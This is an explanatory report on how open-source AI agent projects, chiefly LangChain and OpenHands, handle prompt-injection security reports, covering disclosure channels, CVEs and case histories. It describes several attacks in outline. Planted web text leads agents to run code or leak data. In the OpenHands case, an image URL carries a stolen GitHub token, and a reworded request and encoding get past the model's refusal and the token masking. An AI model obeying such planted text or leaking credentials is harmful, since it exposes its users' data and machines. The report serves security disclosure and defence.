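# How open-source AI agent projects handle security reports about prompt injection

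## How a prompt-injection report reaches an open-source project and how it can end

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, and ordinary software carries them out. The term still has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a user's goals. Many popular agents are open source, so anyone may read the code, run it and propose changes. A group of maintainers decides which changes to accept and resolves reports about the project.

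These programs share a weakness called prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if its user had written it. Researchers and users have reported examples to agent projects for several years. Software projects have established routines for handling security reports, but these developed around bugs that someone can find in the code and remove, so they suit prompt injection poorly.

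### Why a model follows planted text

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. Near the bottom of the page, its owner has asked any AI system reading it to end with praise for the site. The assistant receives the user's request and the page as one run of text, so it may well add the praise even though the user didn't want it.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can now reliably prevent SQL injection with "parameterised queries", which keep the contents of the form separate from the command so that the database cannot execute them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,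 David C considers the analogy dangerous because a language model has no way to enforce that separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and only people divide that text into "instructions" and "data".

Developers can train a model to give priority to its user, label outside text as such, or run a detector over that text. All of these lower the odds of a successful attack, but David C expects none of them to eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that models do not behave identically on every run and that an attacker can rephrase a request without limit. He therefore considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure.

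Some reports are mishandled because developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison finds that developers who confuse the two often dismiss prompt injection as someone else's embarrassment, even though its victim is the user.

### The lethal trifecta

An unwanted compliment does no harm. Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination that turns the same weakness into theft:

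- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

An email agent can easily have all three, because it can read messages from strangers, search the inbox, and send mail. A stranger's message could ask it to collect sensitive correspondence and forward it, an example that the Frontier Model Forum also uses. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three abilities. The trifecta tests only for exfiltration, meaning the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. It does not cover other harms. For example, an agent that runs commands could delete a user's files without sending data to anyone.

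Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out, but the models remained as easy to mislead as before. That fix is harder to apply when users assemble their own agents from separate tools, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages. One tool may supply the private data and another may be able to send it out, and neither tool's developer chose the combination.

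### From a finding to a public record

Most open-source agent projects keep their code on GitHub, and its features largely determine who learns of a report.

| Stage | Who can see it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public issue | Everyone, immediately | Maintainers answer, label and close it |
| Private report | The reporter, authorised maintainers and people they invite | Maintainers accept, question or close it |
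| Pull request | Everyone, unless the work happens in a private copy of the code | Maintainers merge or decline it |
| Security advisory | Collaborators see the draft; everyone sees the published notice | The project's owners, administrators or security managers publish it |
| CVE | Everyone, after publication | An authorised numbering body assigns it |

An issue is a public report or request on the project's page. It is the easiest channel to use, but anyone can read it, so it should not contain the details of an unfixed flaw. A careful reporter first looks for the project's security policy, usually a file named SECURITY.md, which explains how to report flaws and which reports the project accepts. If there isn't one, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* recommends opening an issue that asks for a security contact without giving any information about the bug.

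GitHub's *Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers* (2022) introduced private reporting as an option that maintainers could switch on, and it remains optional. A project can have a security policy and no private form, or the reverse. According to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, the form requires a summary, details, a proof of concept and a statement of impact by default. Reporters can also tick a box to disclose AI assistance. To protect maintainers from spam, GitHub lets one person send a project at most five reports a day. By default, a project accepts ten a day from all reporters combined, excluding those it has marked as trusted, so a genuine report may be delayed on a busy day.

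Maintainers then have wide discretion. Under GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities*, accepting a report turns it into a draft advisory but does not make it public. Maintainers can discuss it in comments the reporter cannot see. They can also close the report, and GitHub advises but does not require them to explain why.

A public pull request (a proposed code change) that fixes a security flaw also shows readers where the flaw is, so GitHub offers a temporary private copy of the code where the reporter and maintainers can work on the fix. Only maintainers can merge it. They may then publish a security advisory, which lists the affected versions, the severity and any fix. GitHub's *Publishing a repository security advisory* warns that if an advisory names no fixed version, users get an automatic alert but have no safe version to move to. Maintainers sometimes publish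 one anyway, and GitHub's *Repository security advisories* asks those who plan no fix to say so clearly and suggest precautions.

The last stage is assigning a CVE, a public identifier for the flaw. Maintainers can request one from GitHub, which usually reviews requests within 72 hours, but they do not have to. Other bodies can also assign CVEs, and a project that objects to one must raise the objection with the body that assigned it, according to GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE*. An advisory on a project's own page therefore shows that its maintainers chose to publish it, but a CVE may have been assigned without their agreement.

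### Severity scores and the 90-day custom

A CVE usually comes with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Current versions run from 0 to 10, and *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, rates scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. NIST warns that the score measures severity and is "not a measure of risk". The base score covers a flaw's innate characteristics and leaves out the user's circumstances. This matters for agents because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the same injection might do little in a tightly confined agent but cause a serious leak in one with broad access to files and stored passwords.

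Scores also get less independent checking than they used to. NIST (2026) announced in April that its National Vulnerability Database would no longer routinely add its own score when the body that submitted the CVE had already supplied one. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the staff could not keep up. A score such as "9.1, critical" beside an agent's name may therefore be only one party's estimate.

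In coordinated disclosure, the reporter tells the project privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to make 90 days the customary limit. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix appears. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, unless the vendor can promise a fix within another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

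Google Project Zero (2019) reports granting 10 deadline extensions in 2,103 cases and credits its deadline policy with a 40% faster response from one vendor. That policy does not bind open-source projects or the people who report to them. GitHub sets no specific deadline, but it accepts publication when maintainers have not replied or have asked the reporter to wait too long.

Disclosure deadlines for prompt-injection flaws often pass without a fix. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a flaw a day in AI tools, most of them coding agents. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, noted an "alarming number" of cases in which the vendor had not fixed the problem after 90 or 120 days. OpenHands, one of the open-source projects on Rehberger's list, left a privately reported flaw unfixed for 148 days.

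AI is also putting the custom under strain. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the 90-day window is based on the assumption that the finder is probably the only person to have noticed the bug. The developers of the kernel, the core of Linux, no longer assume this. Their *Security bugs* policy requires reporters to treat bugs found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to report the same one, often on the same day. The maintainer Jeremy Stanley was also "sorely tempted" to give up secrecy for such reports, and *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) found maintainers of Linux and of internet name servers leaning the same way. Their reasoning also applies to the simpler kinds of prompt injection, which take only a well-placed sentence to try.

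### Six ways a report can end

Each outcome has a test that an outsider can apply to the public record:

1. Fixed in code: a released version stops the reported attack without any action by the user beyond updating.
2. Reduced by a changed default or an extra approval: the attack still works for a user who restores the old setting or approves the step.
3. Met with a warning in the documentation: the text that users read has changed and the program has not.
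4. Ruled out of scope: a maintainer or the security policy states that the project does not treat this kind of problem as its own vulnerability.
5. Closed without a stated reason: the status has changed, and nobody has explained why or linked a change to the code.
6. Never answered: no maintainer has replied by a given date.

Real replies don't always fit a single item on the list. When the security firm Zenity reported an injection attack to the makers of Cursor, a commercial coding tool, they classified it as a "known issue" and also recommended that users review each MCP server (a connector to an outside tool) before installing it. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes this reply and two statements from Google that seem to conflict. A researcher who reported data theft through Antigravity, Google's coding tool, said the company had marked the report as intended behaviour.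 Google's own page for bug hunters, however, listed data theft by prompt injection as a known issue that it was working to fix and would not pay rewards for. A company can therefore call a report "out of scope" because it sees no flaw, or because it sees one but doesn't want more reports of it.

The word "closed" in these records can be misleading, because on GitHub it describes only the state of a ticket. Maintainers close issues they have fixed, but they also close duplicates, reports they disagree with and reports they cannot reproduce, and many projects run scripts that close anything without recent activity. A closed pull request may contain a good fix that nobody merged. Even Project Zero, which keeps unusually careful records, moves a report off its open list when it is marked "Fixed", "Working as Intended" or "Won't Fix". An issue may also stay open after the flaw is fixed because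 the maintainer forgot to close it.

When a project marks a report "fixed", it has normally blocked one route for an attack, such as a feature that loads images from any address the model writes. The model is still just as easy to mislead, so a later report can describe an attack that uses a different route.

### Whose problem is it?

Hardly anyone in this dispute believes that an agent project can make its model immune. The disagreement is over what follows.

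On one view, prompt injection is a property of models, so no agent project can patch it. Most maintainers of open-source agents did not train the model and cannot change how it processes text. An injection-only report shows that planted text misleads the model but not that any login check, permission rule or sandbox failed, so it gives them no faulty code to correct. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that even OpenAI, which trains its own models, has conceded that some attacks on its browser agent are likely here to stay. Ordinary security practice partly supports this view. A vulnerability usually involves crossing a trust boundary, a point where software is supposed to check or limit what less trusted data or people can do. The Linux kernel developers ask reporters to consider whether a bug crosses one before they report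 it. If a user gives an agent command-line access and turns off the approval prompts, there may be no check left to fail. OpenClaw's policy follows this view and does not count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability.

The reply is that the project is responsible for the result because its maintainers picked the tools, set the defaults and decided when the program asks before acting. David C gives an account of models that the first camp would accept, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Because the model is "inherently confusable", designers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and should constrain those tools with ordinary software that planted text cannot override. He favours a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. If a system cannot tolerate the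 remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

Willison cites a precedent from browsers, a 2019 guideline from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Chromium's security team generally refuses new features that combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, rather than waiting for programmers to stop making mistakes.

The two sides disagree mostly because fixing these flaws can make an agent less useful. It seemed to Willison that most of the flaws vendors left open in the summer of 2025 were ones they could not fix without making the tool much less useful, and he called some of the systems "simply insecure as designed". An agent that cannot read the web, see the user's files or reach the network is safe from the trifecta but not much use for most jobs. The Frontier Model Forum spreads responsibility across model developers,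 deployers, tool providers and users, which is reasonable as a general principle but does not settle what a maintainer should do with a particular report.

The content of the report is a better guide. If it identifies a route for data to leave, a default setting or a missing check in the code the project ships, the maintainers have something to change, and the limits of language models don't justify dismissing the report. If it shows only that a web page misled a model, the first camp is right that no change to the repository will fix the problem. The hard cases involve command execution, which is both the most dangerous thing a coding agent does and the reason people install one. Maintainers can add approvals or a sandbox (a confined environment in which the agent runs), but either will make the agent less convenient to use.

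### What outsiders cannot see

Private reports become public only if someone publishes them. Canonical's *How to apply security patches without the risk of exposing vulnerabilities* explains that only administrators and collaborators can view a project's unpublished advisories. Outsiders therefore don't see a report that maintainers reject in private. Even when an advisory is published, the discussion behind it stays with its collaborators. A project can also look less responsive than it is, because an issue with no public reply may have had a prompt one by email.

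The other gap comes from quiet fixes, where a maintainer repairs the flaw but neither the change nor the release notes mention security. GitHub calls this "not uncommon" and warns that it causes trouble for people who build on the code, since they aren't told that the update is urgent. To anyone studying the record, such a fix looks like routine maintenance, and the report behind it may look ignored.

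GitHub provides no public list of the private reports that a project receives, but Google Project Zero publishes one for the reports it sends. Since July 2025, it has announced reports within about a week of sending them, under a trial that Willis (2025) introduced without changing the 90-day deadline. Its *Reporting Transparency* page gives the recipient, product and dates but withholds the technical details. On 3 November 2026, the page listed six reports as unfixed past their deadline, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products.

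The gaps bias the evidence. Advisories come from maintainers who accepted a report and chose to publish it. Researchers' blog posts tend to cover reports that were refused or went unanswered for a long time, because either gives the researcher a good reason to go public. A private report that ended in a polite, well-argued rejection will probably appear in neither.

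## LangChain: from public issues in 2023 to a formal security policy

LangChain is an open-source library that connects language models to databases, web services and other tools. Most people who install it are programmers building an application for someone else, so a security report about LangChain involves the library's maintainers, the developer who builds on it, and the people who type into the finished application.

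In early 2023 LangChain came with ready-made components called chains. A chain puts a person's request into a prompt, sends the prompt to a model and passes the model's answer to another component, such as a database or a Python interpreter. The earliest reports were about chains that ran whatever code the model wrote.

### Two chains that ran the model's code

LLMMathChain made up for the poor arithmetic of language models at the time. In the example in *LLM Math*, a page of LangChain's early documentation, a user asks for 13 raised to the power .3432. The model writes a short Python program, and the chain runs it and returns about 2.41. But nothing restricted the program to arithmetic, so anyone who could type into the application could ask for different code, and the chain would run it.

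NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* says that someone outside NVIDIA and LangChain reported the flaw in a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and that two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, had found the flaw independently. LangChain had released no mitigation by the end of March, so NVIDIA requested a CVE. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) appeared on 5 April, refers to public issues 814 and 1026, and received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

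A contributor, zachschillaci27, had already proposed a patch that replaced the Python function that ran the code with a more limited one. Include Security, a firm whose later investigation appears in Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, judged this "almost as bad as the initial problem" because an attacker could still run system commands. Other contributors had pointed out at the time that the patch was incomplete.

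The maintainers eventually replaced Python execution in this chain with numexpr, a library that evaluates mathematical expressions. NVIDIA lists 0.0.141 as the first fixed version, while the vulnerability database Safety lists 0.0.142. LangChain's *Commit Graph* shows that a contributor was using 0.0.141 by 17 April, so the fix took about eleven weeks from the first issue. On 10 July, a developer who had not heard about the fix wrote in *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023) that the flaw still had "no official mitigation".

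In September 2023, GitHub's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023) warned that an attacker could also run code through the evaluation function in numexpr, the replacement. LangChain responded by making numexpr an optional dependency in version 0.0.308.

PALChain was harder to fix because it cannot work without executing code. It turns a question into a Python program and runs the program to get the answer. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-25499* (2023) credits the report to a researcher who goes by Lyutoon, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) links it to public issue 5872 and dates the CVE to 3 July. On 10 July, the proposed mitigation was still an open pull request. It would block imports and some dangerous functions and limit how long the code could run. A developer who wrote about it that day thought it was a good step but did not fully fix the vulnerability.

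Positive Technologies lists version 0.0.236 as fixed, but the doubts about the fix were justified. In October, GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) recorded a way around the restrictions, and Safety lists two further CVEs, both with 2024 identifiers, for incomplete fixes.

Besides its original CVE number, issue 5872 received Tenable's *CVE-2023-36188* (2023), GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) and GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) within six weeks. Anyone who judges LangChain by its number of CVEs will therefore count one faulty component four times.

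### The experimental package

On 22 July 2023 the maintainers released a separate package, `langchain_experimental`. They announced on GitHub that the package would hold every chain and agent that executed arbitrary Python or SQL (the database query language), along with anything that had a CVE. Developers had a week to change their applications before the maintainers removed the old copies from the main package. In the announcement, the maintainers listed the vulnerabilities that the move "addresses", including those in PALChain, and also promised "zero changes to functionality" in the components that moved.

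Both statements were accurate in a sense, since the main package no longer contained the dangerous code but the code itself worked exactly as before. LangChain (2023) described the change in a post titled *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*. The team wrote that the library had begun as a highly experimental project and that, as it matured, they wanted to separate the uses that raised security concerns from those that did not.

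The move also resolved two flaws that NVIDIA had reported privately on 20 April. One let an attacker choose which web address a chain fetched, and the other let an attacker run database commands. NVIDIA found that both were still exploitable in version 0.0.193. It published the details with LangChain's approval after the maintainers had removed the affected chains from the main package. The two teams seem to have been on good terms, since each publicly thanked the other.

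Some users found out about the change when their software broke. One, who was building a database agent, could not import SQLDatabaseChain from either package. Another, whose application relied on agents for databases and tables, asked how much disruption to expect.

The maintainers then added warnings in LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*. They told developers not to use PALChain on untrusted input and admitted that its built-in restrictions would not stop a sophisticated attacker. Python code is very hard to confine from within Python, so a proper sandbox has to sit outside the program. Setting one up was therefore "the responsibility of the user of this code". In the package's general warning, LangChain also cautions that a component without a security notice may still be unsafe.

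The move gave developers who had never needed PALChain a safer library once they updated. Those who did need it had to install a package whose name indicated the risk, a real obstacle that probably made a few of them reconsider. But the same attack still worked on the same code, so developers who installed the package had to contain the model themselves.

It also misled people who looked for a fix. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, was experimenting with a LangChain agent that answered questions about its ratings by writing Python. When Include Security reviewed the design, it found a CVE for that agent with advice to upgrade to version 0.0.325 or later. The maintainers had moved the agent to the experimental package and described the change as deprecating it, but Include Security found it "fully exploitable" there. The US National Vulnerability Database and the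 security company Snyk had listed the problem as patched. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed to run model-written Python and began trying other approaches.

Include Security also traced contributors' proposals for a real sandbox, which would have used a restricted form of Python, a small container, or WebAssembly (a format for running code in isolation). After three of these discussions went quiet without a decision, an automated account called dosubot closed them. LangChain later released a sandbox that runs untrusted Python in WebAssembly, so at least one of the proposals was workable.

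LangChain had hoped that the split would let it accept experimental features faster, and in October 2023 it added another maths chain, LLMSymbolicMathChain, to the experimental package. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) records that attackers could run arbitrary code through this chain because it passed text to a maths library that evaluated the text as Python. The maintainers had corrected much the same mistake in LLMMathChain about six months before adding the new chain.

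### What the policy accepts, and who gets paid

LangChain has changed its reporting rules several times since.

| Period | Where to report open-source flaws | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to mid-2025 | huntr, a bounty platform for AI software | Usually $125 or $20 for an accepted report |
| Before the February 2026 revision | GitHub's private form, plus an email | Occasional rewards for core packages and popular integrations |
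| February 2026 | The same | Rewards for serious flaws, with a proposed range of $500 to $4,000 |
| December 2026 | Intigriti, another reporting platform | None promised, although the page shows past payouts |

The huntr arrangement began with LangChain's pull request *Updated security policy*, which excluded the experimental package from bounties. LangChain warned that reports about that package would be marked "as interesting or waste of time" and published. Under a later version of the rules, which LangChain proposed replacing in early 2026, the package was out of scope altogether, and code carrying a security notice would probably be out of scope too. The maintainers could therefore use PALChain's warning to developers as a reason to reject later reports about it.

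LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 9 February 2026, usually rejects prompt injection reports "without demonstrated exploitability". It also rejects reports that come mainly from AI or other automated tools, and sets a target of four business days for a first response.

LangChain's current rules are more precise. Its Intigriti page asks for reports of flaws in a project's default behaviour or in configurations that developers commonly use, attacks on its build and release process, and leaked credentials. LangChain treats prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it is the "delivery mechanism" for exploiting a flaw in the framework's own code. A report that shows only an injection therefore doesn't qualify, but one that shows planted text reaching a faulty function should be considered. Some repositories also have a threat model, a file that lists the project's trust boundaries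 and the risks it has already accepted.

LangChain excludes flaws in the developer's own code, deprecated features, unusual or deliberately insecure configurations, templates, examples and starter projects. Under LangChain's *Security policy*, developers are responsible for giving the model only the permissions it needs, preferring read-only database credentials, running agents in a container, and assuming that the model may do anything its credentials allow.

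The page describes the programme as "without bounties", yet its statistics show $13,250 in payouts at an average of $631, or about 21 payments. LangChain may have stopped paying, or it may still pay at its discretion, which the rules allow. Either way, payment is not guaranteed. By early December 2026, LangChain had accepted 25 of 190 submissions. First responses took just under two weeks on average, and decisions took just under three.

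It is hard to tell from those figures whether the rejections were fair. Participants must agree not to discuss a vulnerability without written consent, and many of the other 165 reports may have been careless or duplicates.

### How later reports fared

The older reports on huntr are easier to examine because the platform shows their titles and outcomes. In January and February 2024, it marked two reports as "informative", which brought no payment. One described command injection in PALChain, the other described a prompt injection leading to code execution, and both were rated critical. In September 2024, a report that a prompt could give an attacker remote control of the machine was marked "not applicable".

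That same month, huntr listed a $125 payment and a CVE for a prompt injection in GraphCypherQAChain, which has a model write queries for a graph database. In all of these cases, software executed text from the model. The exclusion of the experimental package may explain the PALChain ruling, but a reporter would have struggled to predict the next ruling from these outcomes.

Decisions on reports about web requests also varied. In February 2024, huntr listed as "not applicable" a report that LangChain's request tools could be made to fetch any address. In 2025, a different researcher reported the same general kind of flaw in a toolkit for web requests, and that report received a high severity rating and a CVE. The two reports may have differed in ways their titles do not show.

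CVE-2025-68664, which affected `langchain-core`, the foundation of the library, is the clearest test of the current approach. According to Security Affairs' *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure*, the researcher Yarden Porat reported it on 4 December 2025, and it received a severity score of 9.3. LangChain can save its objects as data and load them later, using an internal marker to recognise them. The functions that saved the data did not check whether an outsider had inserted the same marker, so when the application loaded the data, LangChain treated the outsider's text as one of its own trusted objects.

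Such text could come from a model's answer, among other sources. If a planted instruction leads the model to include the marker, and the application saves and reloads the answer, the injection exploits an ordinary programming error. LangChain fixed that error in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). The record was public by 24 December, at most 20 days after Porat's report, whereas the LLMMathChain case had taken almost four times as long.

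### Can a library know what its users will allow?

LangChain's position rests on the fact that its maintainers can't see how each developer deploys the code. The same PALChain code may run in a sealed container with nothing worth stealing or on a server that holds customer records. Only the developer knows which passwords, files and networks the model can reach and can put a sandbox around the whole program. PALChain's history supports this argument, since every attempt to make the component safe through built-in restrictions left a gap.

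But developers rarely work out those privileges from scratch. They copy an example and keep its settings. The LLMMathChain example gave the model an entire programming language to calculate a power, when a developer who copied it needed only a calculator. LangChain later removed that access and the chain could still do arithmetic, so the library had chosen to grant more than the task required. NVIDIA described the vulnerable chains as apparently "provided largely as examples" of what LangChain could do, partly to reassure readers about the core library, but newcomers copy the examples first.

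Warnings only partly solve this problem. In 2023, one user found several public projects on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and applications, that used LangChain's table-reading agents despite the caution in the documentation. The current policy also leaves a gap, because reports of dangerous examples are out of scope.

Tenable's *CVE-2024-21513* describes a flaw in an experimental database chain that an attacker could reach by influencing the prompt. The attacker could break out of the application to steal files and make connections from the underlying machine, but gained no extra access to the database. Developers who followed LangChain's advice to restrict database credentials would therefore still have been exposed, and only a sandbox around the whole application would have helped.

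Responsibility should depend on whether a component can do its job with less power. LLMMathChain could, so LangChain was right to change the code and should have done so sooner. PALChain exists to run programs, so the developer has to provide the sandbox. The library can still prevent people from turning on code execution by accident, and requiring them to install a package named "experimental" helps.

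## OpenHands: a private report that went 148 days without a fix

OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin, is an open-source coding agent from the company All Hands AI. A user gives it a programming task, and it reads files, browses the web and runs commands, usually with nobody watching each step. Because All Hands AI supplies the whole program, including the chat window, it can shift less responsibility to others than LangChain's maintainers, who could leave many decisions to developers who built applications with their library.

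In March 2025 Johann Rehberger, the researcher who published a flaw a day that August, sent the project two private reports about prompt injection. One described how to steal data through images, and the other how to make the agent run an attacker's program.

### How an image can carry data out

The OpenHands chat window displayed images that the model included in its replies. A browser loads an image from another site by requesting its address, which can contain extra text. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in a web page, source file or uploaded document to try to make the model write an image address with private data attached. When the reply appeared, the browser would send the data to the attacker's server without a click from the user.

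Rehberger describes the theft in *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He targeted a GitHub token, a credential that lets the agent work on the user's repositories. The model at first refused to send the token to a stranger's server, and OpenHands masked the token wherever it recognised it in the output. Rehberger reworded his request to get past the refusal and had the agent encode the token to get past the masking. He concluded that some vendors rely too heavily on the model's behaviour for security.

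He suggested that OpenHands refuse to load images from untrusted sites, which would not require changing the model. It could do this with a content security policy, for instance, which lists the places from which a browser may load a page's content. Some other vendors show the user the full address and ask for approval before loading an image. Blocking images is practical for an open-source agent, since OpenClaw's *Security model* describes an interface that blocks them from all but a few outside hosts. Researchers have found the same image problem in Cline, in Eclipse Theia and, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14898*, in OpenAI's Codex desktop app.

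### Five months of inquiries

Rehberger submitted both reports on 13 March 2025 through the security tab of the project's GitHub page. He followed up a week later and heard nothing. By 30 March nobody had triaged (initially assessed) the reports, so he opened a public ticket saying that the project was not triaging security issues. Someone confirmed there that a person would look at his report. Rehberger's account doesn't give the ticket number or say who replied. He had hoped to present the image flaw and its fix in a conference keynote at the end of March, but removed the flaw from the talk because there was no fix.

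The customary 90-day disclosure period ended on 11 June. Rehberger asked again on 18 June and got no reply. On 10 July he followed up again and told All Hands AI that he would publish in August. He published the image flaw on 9 August, 148 days after reporting it by his own count (the dates are 149 days apart).

Rehberger received a response on the day he published. He called this an "interesting coincidence", but acknowledged that an email he had sent outside GitHub the day before might have prompted it. He does not describe the response, but says he hopes improvements will follow.

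The project may not have responded at first because nobody saw the private report of 13 March. GitHub notifies a project's administrators and security managers about such a report only if they have notifications switched on and either watch all activity in the repository or subscribe to security alerts. That cannot explain the later silence in June and July, because by then at least one person at the project had answered the public ticket.

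All of these dates come from Rehberger. If they are right, the image report was closest to "never answered" when he published it. Someone had promised to look at it, but no one had accepted it, disputed it or ruled it out of scope.

### The report on code execution

Rehberger published the second flaw on 10 August, in Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*. He asked the agent only to visit a web page. Text on the page led it to download and run a program that gave him remote control of the machine. He had reused the text from an earlier attack on Anthropic's computer-use agent, changing only the program to download.

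The project handled both reports the same way, leaving follow-ups unanswered, although they called for different replies. The image report came with a narrow fix. The other report concerned running commands, which is what people install OpenHands to do, and Rehberger's suggestions would only have reduced the risk. He proposed warnings in the documentation, a monitor for injected text, controls on outgoing network connections, and a feature that asks the user before the agent runs a command or browses to another site.

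All Hands AI could reasonably have answered the second report by pointing to its instructions, which tell people who run OpenHands on their own computers to use a sandbox. The sandbox limits an attacker to the code, data and secrets inside it. Rehberger acknowledged this, but pointed out that the sandbox does not stop the image leak, because the user's own machine sends the request for the image. A maintainer who had compared the reports would probably have fixed the image flaw first and argued about the other. Neither report got a decision, and nothing in Rehberger's account suggests that the maintainers had rejected them on principle, so it is more likely that nobody was working through the reports at all.

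### What changed after publication

OpenHands published its own discussion of the danger, *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025), on 14 August, five days after the first post. It describes tests in which OpenHands refused to run a suspicious script or send out the user's GitHub token. When the testers made the script's address look more innocent, the agent went further and tried to examine the script. Brennan called such refusals "a soft block, not a hard one" and warned that other models might be more willing to obey. Rehberger had also seen the agent refuse to hand over a token, and had found a way around the refusal.

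Brennan and Rehberger agree that a sandbox leaves the secrets inside it exposed, but they disagree about how easily an attacker could reach the agent. Brennan had seen "proof of concept" attacks on OpenHands but no real one, and thought an attacker would have to persuade a user to point the agent at a compromised page or project. He compared this to persuading a programmer to install a random software package. Rehberger thinks that coding agents often look things up online and readily follow links.

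Neither gives figures, but Brennan's comparison seems too reassuring. Rehberger also warned about GitHub issues, and OpenHands has a service that works on them. Strangers can write in those issues on a public repository, so an attacker may not have to persuade the user of anything.

Brennan considered approval prompts a stopgap because they make the agent much less useful. He said the company had worked with the security firm Invariant Labs on an analyzer that checks the agent's planned actions for threats. He also said organisations that host OpenHands themselves can impose strict network rules on the sandbox, though small startups may not have the time or expertise. He did not mention image loading, and network rules that apply only inside the sandbox would not stop the user's browser from fetching an image.

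There is no documented fix for the image problem. The release notes from August 2025 to February 2026, copied in changelogs-info's *OpenHands*, contain no entry about blocking remote images. The notes for OpenHands' *Agent Canvas 1.15.0* (2026), released a year after Rehberger's post, contain none either. By July 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Openhands package* had one entry, for a different flaw.

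The maintainers may still have fixed the problem without announcing it. Many of their release notes end with a line such as "Fixed multiple UI bugs", and in December 2025 they rebuilt the application on new agent software, which could have changed how the chat window handles images. The closest thing to a security response in the notes is a "risk analyzer" from 2 September 2025. Judging by its place in the project's numbering, a contributor had proposed it well before Rehberger published. It also targets actions such as commands, not the image loading that happens when a browser displays a reply.

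### A published advisory for a more ordinary bug

The different flaw in GitLab's list is CVE-2026-33718. According to GitHub's *OpenHands is Vulnerable to Command Injection through its Git Diff Handler* (2026), a project member published the advisory on 23 March 2026. Command injection is an old kind of bug in which a program inserts outside text into a system command without checking it. OpenHands lets users see what has changed in a file, and its server took the file's name from a web request and put it straight into a command.

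The full text is in OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities, as *GHSA-7h8w-hj9j-8rjw* (2026). Any logged-in user could run commands in the agent's sandbox with full administrative rights. The flaw's severity score was 7.6, or high. The project acknowledged that users may already tell the agent to run commands, but it treated the flaw as a vulnerability because it "bypasses the normal channels".

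That reason is stronger than it first appears, because a command hidden in a file name would presumably avoid the checks on a user's request to the agent. The model may refuse such a request, the analyzer may flag it, and an administrator may be able to find it later in the conversation. The difference matters most on a server that many employees share, and very little to someone who runs OpenHands alone on a laptop and could have asked for the same command.

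The flaw was also easy to recognise as a bug without deciding how far to trust a language model. A field for file names should never run a command, whatever the user's permissions, and programmers have standard ways to prevent it.

The databases disagree about how serious the flaw is and which versions it affects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-106* (2026), an entry taken from the Python community's advisory database, rates it 9.9, or critical. That score assumes that the damage can spread beyond the faulty component, while the lower score assumes that it cannot. The US National Vulnerability Database added no score of its own. Its entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-33718 Detail* (2026), describes the flaw as starting in version 1.5.0, which is the version that fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33718* (2026) correctly lists every earlier version as affected. Anyone who relied on NVD's description could have concluded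 that an old, vulnerable copy was safe.

| | Image loading | Code execution | CVE-2026-33718 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could attack | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Any logged-in user |
| What went wrong | The chat window contacted an untrusted site | The agent obeyed planted text and ran a program | The server ran part of a file name as a command |
| Date of private report | 13 March 2025 | 13 March 2025 | Not public |
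| Project's advisory | None listed | None listed | 23 March 2026 |
| Fix | None documented | None documented | Version 1.5.0 |

The file-name bug, which required a login, got an advisory, a CVE and a fixed version, while the two attacks that strangers could carry out got none of these. The type of flaw is a fair explanation for the code execution attack, since no check had failed. It fits the image flaw less well, because that flaw, much like the file-name bug, was a specific behaviour of the project's own software with a specific remedy.

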